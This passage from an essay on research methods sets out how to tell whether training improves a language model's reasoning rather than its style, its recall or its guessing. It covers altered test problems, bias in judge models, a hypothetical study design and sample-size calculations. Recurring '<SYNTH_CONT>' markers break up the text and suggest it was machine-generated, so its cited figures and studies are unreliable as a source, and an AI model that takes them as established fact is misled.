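| Starting model | 50% | 40% | | | |
| Method A | 70% | 58% | +20 | +18 | −2 |
| Method B | 70% | 43% | +20 | +3 | −17 |

Nearly all of method A's gain carried over to the altered problems, while most of method B's was specific to the original ones. If researchers tested only the trained models, they might attribute the whole 12-point drop on altered problems to method A, although the model already had a 10-point drop before training.

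In the 2024 results, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model (version 0.3) scored 44.0% on the original questions and 40.0% on versions with new names and numbers. Its instruction-tuned version scored 56.0% and 50.0%. These are gains of 12 and 10 points, so the gain was 2 points smaller on the altered questions. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 original questions, and instruction tuning isn't specifically training in reasoning. Even with 500 problems in each set, chance alone can typically shift the difference by about 4 points when accuracy is near 50%.

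Leaving out the starting model's scores can reverse how a result is interpreted. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the easiest of five levels of mathematics problems. It then solved 97.5% of the easiest test problems and 32.5% of the hardest. They took the gap as a sign that the model had learned shallow heuristics that fail on hard problems. But their appendix shows that the starting model scored 92.5% and 22.5%, so training on easy problems added 5 points on the easiest problems and 10 on the hardest. Judging by the scores, each level probably had about 40 test problems, which makes the 10-point gain only four problems. The gain is weak evidence of transfer, but it contradicts the claim that the skill failed to carry over.

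Chen and colleagues also replaced standard mathematical rules with invented ones. For example, the model had to count the divisors of 12 by adding 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them. The right answer was then 5, but the model answered 6. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% under the invented rules. Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows, but they don't report how it scored under the same rules before training, so we can't tell whether training improved or harmed its ability to follow new rules.

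### Unfamiliar topics

Chen and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested them and the starting model on five sets of 80 problems, ordered by how much their content differed from the training problems. The table shows each trained model's gain over the starting model in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
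| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |

The 7B model gained 9.75 points less on the farthest problems than on the closest. In both models the gain shrank steadily with distance, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the topic. The claim that accuracy "collapses" on distant problems is too strong, since a 2.5-point difference is two problems out of 80. The training set was also unusually narrow by design, so training on more varied problems may transfer better.

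Even the farthest problems were still mathematics. A test in another subject is more demanding. For example, the advantage Wen and colleagues found after training on mathematics was absent on Minerva, which includes physics questions. But a new subject also requires new knowledge. A model might fail a chemistry problem because it doesn't know a reaction, even if its reasoning has improved.

### When the altered problem is harder

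Many alterations make a problem harder, which can change the difference of gains even if the model never recalls an answer. Suppose the original problems take five steps, the altered ones take ten, and a model must get every step right to succeed. If training raises its per-step reliability from 70% to 80%, its accuracy rises by 16 points on the original problems and 8 on the altered ones, a difference of −8. If reliability rises from 90% to 95%, the gains are 18 and 25 points, a difference of +7. In both cases, per-step reliability improved equally on the original and altered problems.

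Some alterations change the reasoning a problem requires, not just how familiar it is. *ReverseMath* (2026) supplies the original answer and asks for one of the numbers that had been given. The triangle problem would become "One leg is 5 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. How long is the other leg?", which requires solving an equation. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) includes hard alterations that defeat a shortcut but also require more advanced skills. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a change, but scored below half when the task added a step in which they first had to infer missing information from what the program had done.

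Changing the numbers in a problem can change the mathematics and make the problem harder. To avoid this, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes only how the problem is presented, but a model may still recognize the original and recall its answer. Researchers can also measure the difference in difficulty by testing a model that probably hasn't seen the originals. If that model also loses 10 points on the altered problems, recall isn't needed to explain a 10-point drop in the model under study.

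### What a transferred gain shows

A gain that carries over to altered problems is evidence against recall and against shortcuts that work only on the originals, but it doesn't rule out a change of style. If training only taught the model to put its answer where the grader looks for it, accuracy would rise on both the original and the altered problems, possibly by about the same amount. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the starting model did far better without the standard chat format. Researchers should therefore test the starting model with the prompt that suits it best and grade its answers leniently on format.

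Transfer to unfamiliar tasks doesn't show that the traces are valid or faithful, because it is measured only by correct answers. In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, a model trained on traces swapped between problems solved nearly all the mazes of an unfamiliar type but wrote no valid traces.

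## A study design that separates reasoning from style

Each test described so far rules out only some explanations of a gain. A study that combines the tests can rule out more, as long as the researchers work out beforehand what results each explanation predicts.

Suppose a laboratory invents a training method called Backcheck, which is outcome-reward training with a bonus for checking steps before answering. Accuracy on competition problems rises from 50% to 62%. The traces also get longer, with more headings and many lines like "Let me check this against the problem". The laboratory wants to claim that Backcheck improves reasoning.

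### Defining the claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers argued that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

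Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a higher score isn't necessarily due to better logic. They recommend measuring such components separately. Where a term has no agreed definition, they recommend stating what it excludes, such as repeating memorized answers in the case of reasoning.

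A higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of better reasoning in particular. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The model rankings from reasoning benchmarks resembled those from knowledge benchmarks about as much as they resembled one another. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The study doesn't show that training can't improve reasoning alone, because general ability may raise all of these scores together.

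For Backcheck, a suitable claim would be that training increases the share of the model's traces that are valid on competition problems it has not seen. This claim doesn't cover faithfulness or readability, which need their own measures.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, d′ measures how well graders distinguish valid traces from invalid ones, and a lower criterion means they are more lenient. An asterisk marks a prediction that also fits the first row, so confirming it can't separate the two explanations.

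| What training changed | Accuracy | Valid traces on shared problems | Graders' d′ and criterion | Hint admission | Dependence on trace content | Gain on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More valid steps | Up | Up | Both same | Same | Same or up | Carries over |
| Clearer writing only | Same | Same | d′ up, criterion same | Same* | Same* | None |
| More persuasive writing only | Same | Same | d′ same or down, criterion down | Same* | Same* | None |
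| Better recall | Up* | Same, or up* | Both same* | Same* | Down | Little or none |
| Better guessing | Up* | Same | Both same* | Same* | Down | May carry over* |
| Greater faithfulness | Same | Same | Both same* | Up | Same* | None |

If Backcheck made steps valid more often, graders would approve more traces only because more traces were valid. The prediction for d′ is the least certain in this row, because training could remove obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones.

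Clearer writing would help graders find errors without changing the arguments, so it should hardly affect accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared shorter and longer attempts in which the same model followed the same plan on the same problem. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempts were half a point less accurate on average. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they were about 2 points more accurate, and the extra text in successful attempts contained more checking but not more elaboration. Real checks are therefore part of the argument, unlike sentences that only announce a check, which are style.

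The predictions for more persuasive writing and clearer writing differ only in the column for graders. Without that measurement, the laboratory can't tell whether the new style helps readers or misleads them.

Better recall is harder to rule out. A model that remembers a whole worked solution will write a valid trace, so it matches the prediction for more valid steps in the first four columns. Only the last two columns can distinguish recall from more valid steps. A model that relies on recall would give the remembered answer even after someone edited the trace, and it would gain little on altered problems.

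A model that has only become better at guessing could still score well on altered problems if their answers follow the same pattern as the originals, such as being small whole numbers. But better guessing would not make more of its reasoning traces valid, and its accuracy should drop when the range of possible answers changes.

Greater faithfulness would increase how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges using a hint, without affecting the other measures. The written reasoning would include more of the model's actual reasons for its answer, whether or not they were good ones.

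Real training can combine these cases. If valid traces became more common and graders also became more lenient, Backcheck would have improved both the arguments and their persuasiveness. The laboratory should report the size of every change rather than only pick the row that fits best.

### Which models to compare

The study needs the starting model, the Backcheck model and a style-only control. The laboratory should train the last two with several seeds each, say five, because results vary from run to run.

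To build the control, the laboratory collects the starting model's attempts, both right and wrong, has another model rewrite them in Backcheck's style without changing the arguments, and fine-tunes the starting model on the results. If an attempt gives the hypotenuse of the 5–12 triangle as 16, the rewritten version might add "Checking this against the problem, the side is 16", which sounds like a check but doesn't test anything.

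Keeping only the right answers would make the control invalid, because the model would learn which arguments work. The laboratory should also confirm that the control's traces resemble Backcheck's in length, headings and checking phrases. If the control's traces are valid as often as Backcheck's, the gain didn't require Backcheck's rewards. If graders like the control's traces as much as Backcheck's but fewer of the control's are valid, the graders are responding to style.

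These comparisons still don't show whether the bonus for checking mattered. To test that, the laboratory needs another set of runs with ordinary outcome rewards, the same problems and the same amount of training.

### Putting each argument in the other's style

The control shows how a change of style affects the model. To find out how it affects graders, the laboratory can rewrite each model's traces in the other model's style, so that graders see both arguments in both styles. The approval rates below are invented.

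| | Starting model's style | Backcheck's style |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's arguments | 50% | 62% |
| Backcheck's arguments | 54% | 66% |

An ordinary blinded comparison would show only the gain from 50% to 66%. The cross-over shows that 12 of those 16 points came from the style and 4 from the arguments.

Effects of this size are plausible with judge models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of the five judge models chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

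*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a way to transfer style. A model answers a question in its own words, and GPT-4.1 then combines the style of that response with the content of a given answer, discarding anything in the response that bears on the decision. For reasoning traces, it would be safer to take the style sample from a different problem, so that none of the sample's argument can end up in the rewritten trace.

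Rewriting also changes things it shouldn't. In *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o rewrote film reviews that started with a vowel so that they no longer did, and it also fixed typos. A reward model scored one original review at −7.6 and its rewrite at −5.6, so changing the first letter appeared to add 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Reber and colleagues therefore compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, since both contain the same accidental improvements. The Backcheck study should likewise rewrite traces into the other style and back before showing them in their own style.

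This correction works only if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It also can't restore an error that the rewriter has removed, so the laboratory has to recheck each answer's validity and report how often rewriting changed it for each model.

Checking whether a rewrite preserves the original reasoning requires more than one method. Wang and Reid used both a program and a judge model to check short and long rewrites. On one set of grade-school problems, the program accepted 28.8% of the short rewrites and 12.9% of the long ones, while the judge model tended to accept more long ones. In 18 of 52 comparisons, the apparent effect of length also changed direction depending on which model did the rewriting.

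Rewriting answers in only one direction is simpler but less informative. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 72 student answers that a judge model had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points, so style was probably not the main cause. But without a rewrite in the other direction, the experiment can't show whether a messy style would make the judge misgrade answers it had graded correctly.

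Measuring d′ requires planted errors. *LIFT* (2025) describes how to create them by having a model write a false step in the style of the step it replaces. These errors may be easier to find than the model's own, so the study should include both kinds.

### How many traces?

Suppose 70% of the starting model's traces are valid and the laboratory wants to detect a rise to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula, which for two independent groups becomes

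n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of traces for each version of the model, and p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' shares of valid traces. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.80, n is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 traces per version. Detecting a smaller rise, from 70% to 75%, would take about 1,250 per version.

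Giving both models the same problems reduces the number of problems needed, because a problem hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If validity on the same problem correlates at 0.3 between the models, about 205 problems are enough.

Grading errors increase the number of traces needed. If a judge approves 91% of valid traces and 38% of flawed ones, as GPT-5.2 Pro did on university proofs, the 10-point rise would appear as 5.3 points, and the laboratory would need about 960 traces per arm.

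The formula also assumes that the traces are independent, and ten traces from the same problem are not. If the model knows the key theorem, most of the ten will be valid, and if it doesn't, most will fail. With m traces per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, N traces are worth only

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Ten traces from each of 29 problems make 290, but if ρ is 0.5 they are worth about 53. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

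Models from a single training run aren't independent either. If a lucky seed made the first Backcheck model unusually careful, that luck will affect all 290 of its traces and any later checkpoints from the same run. The traces are therefore much better evidence about that model than about Backcheck. Suppose validity varies by 5 points between seeds and the laboratory trains five runs each of Backcheck and the control. With 290 traces per arm, spread over the runs, power falls from 80% to 55% at best. Adding traces helps only up to a point, because the variation between runs remains.

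Finding no difference between the arms would not rule out a small improvement. If both arms had 70% valid traces, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7.5 to +7.5 points. This would be strong evidence against a 10-point improvement but not against a 5-point one.

### Fixing the measures in advance

The table of predictions has six columns, so a laboratory has many chances to find a favorable result. If it tested six independent measures at the 5% level and nothing had changed, it would have a 26% chance of at least one significant result. Preregistration, the public recording of measures and analyses before data collection, makes selective reporting easier to detect. The laboratory should name one main measure, here the share of valid traces, and correct for the number of other tests. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies such a correction to every comparison,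 including those a researcher might choose not to report.

Before seeing any results, the laboratory should also choose the classifiers that detect hint admission, because Young got different admission rates from different classifiers on the same traces.

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) is a registered protocol for a study that does much of this. The researchers plan to test whether extended thinking, a setting that makes a model deliberate longer before answering, improves clinical reasoning. Six leading models will answer five urgent-care cases and then 100 more, with and without extended thinking. Graders will score each response from 1 to 3 on 13 aspects of reasoning, such as building a list of possible diagnoses and recognizing uncertainty.

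Two blinded examiners will score each of the 180 responses to the first five cases, and judge models will score them separately. No judge will grade a model from its own family. The judges will then score 3,600 responses to the other cases, but only on aspects where their scores agreed closely enough with the examiners' (a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 and an intraclass correlation above 0.75). Agha and colleagues rejected simple correlation as the standard because a judge's scores can correlate well with people's even when they are all too high.

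The researchers also named two main hypotheses in advance. One is that extended thinking raises scores, especially for reflection. They added it in an amendment before generating any model responses. The registration will not be public until June 2028, so for now readers have to rely on the published protocol. Results are due in winter 2027.

The study doesn't support a claim about training, because it doesn't train any models. For four of the models, the researchers switch extended thinking on and off without changing the model. For the other two, they compare separate models, such as GPT-5.5 and o3, which differ in more than how long they deliberate.

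The protocol also lacks a style-only control. The reflection scores reward awareness of uncertainty and possible cognitive biases, so a model could earn points by mentioning these more often without weighing the evidence any better. Agha and colleagues wrote the rubric to avoid rewarding length or fluency, but they don't plan to use rewritten responses to test whether it does. They explicitly exclude faithfulness and include no edited traces.

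### Is such a study too expensive?

The full study is expensive, but the laboratory can run the cheap tests first and stop if they undermine the claim.

| Test, from cheap to costly | Main expense | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grading, with the best prompt for each model | Computing | The accuracy gain mostly disappears |
| Altered problems | Computing, checking new answers | The gain doesn't carry over |
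| Hint tests and trace edits with a filler control | Computing, judge-model fees | Answers stop depending on the trace, which suggests recall or guessing |
| Validity of about 290 traces per arm | Expert time | Valid traces don't become more common |
| Cross-over rewrite | Rewriting, more expert time | Graders' preference follows the style |
| Style-only control and repeated seeds | Training runs | The control gains as much, or the gain depends on the seed |

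The early tests cost very little. Young paid $48.99 to have a judge model classify 10,276 traces, about half a cent each. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Rewriting reasoning traces would probably cost more per item because they are usually much longer.

Expert grading costs far more. At the Korean lawyers' rate, double-grading 290 traces from each of the three arms would cost about $47,000. The laboratory can avoid much of this cost by using synthetic problems, for which a program can check the traces line by line, but the study would then support a narrower claim.

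The most serious obstacle to this design is the need to repeat training. Few organizations could train a frontier model five times to measure how much results vary with the random seed. Others could repeat the comparison on smaller models, but that wouldn't show how much a large model's results vary. If they train the large model only once, they should limit their claim to that model.

Running the tests in this order creates a bias. If the laboratory trains more seeds only because the first run looked good, that run is probably better than average, so the laboratory should leave it out of the final comparison.

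A small laboratory can still make useful claims from part of the study. If it has only the starting model, one trained model and a set of altered problems, it could report that the accuracy gain carried over to problems with new numbers. If it also grades 290 traces from each model, it could add that this trained model writes valid traces more often than its starting model. With five small runs, a style-only control and a program to check the steps, it could claim that Backcheck itself makes valid traces more common in small models on problems of that kind.
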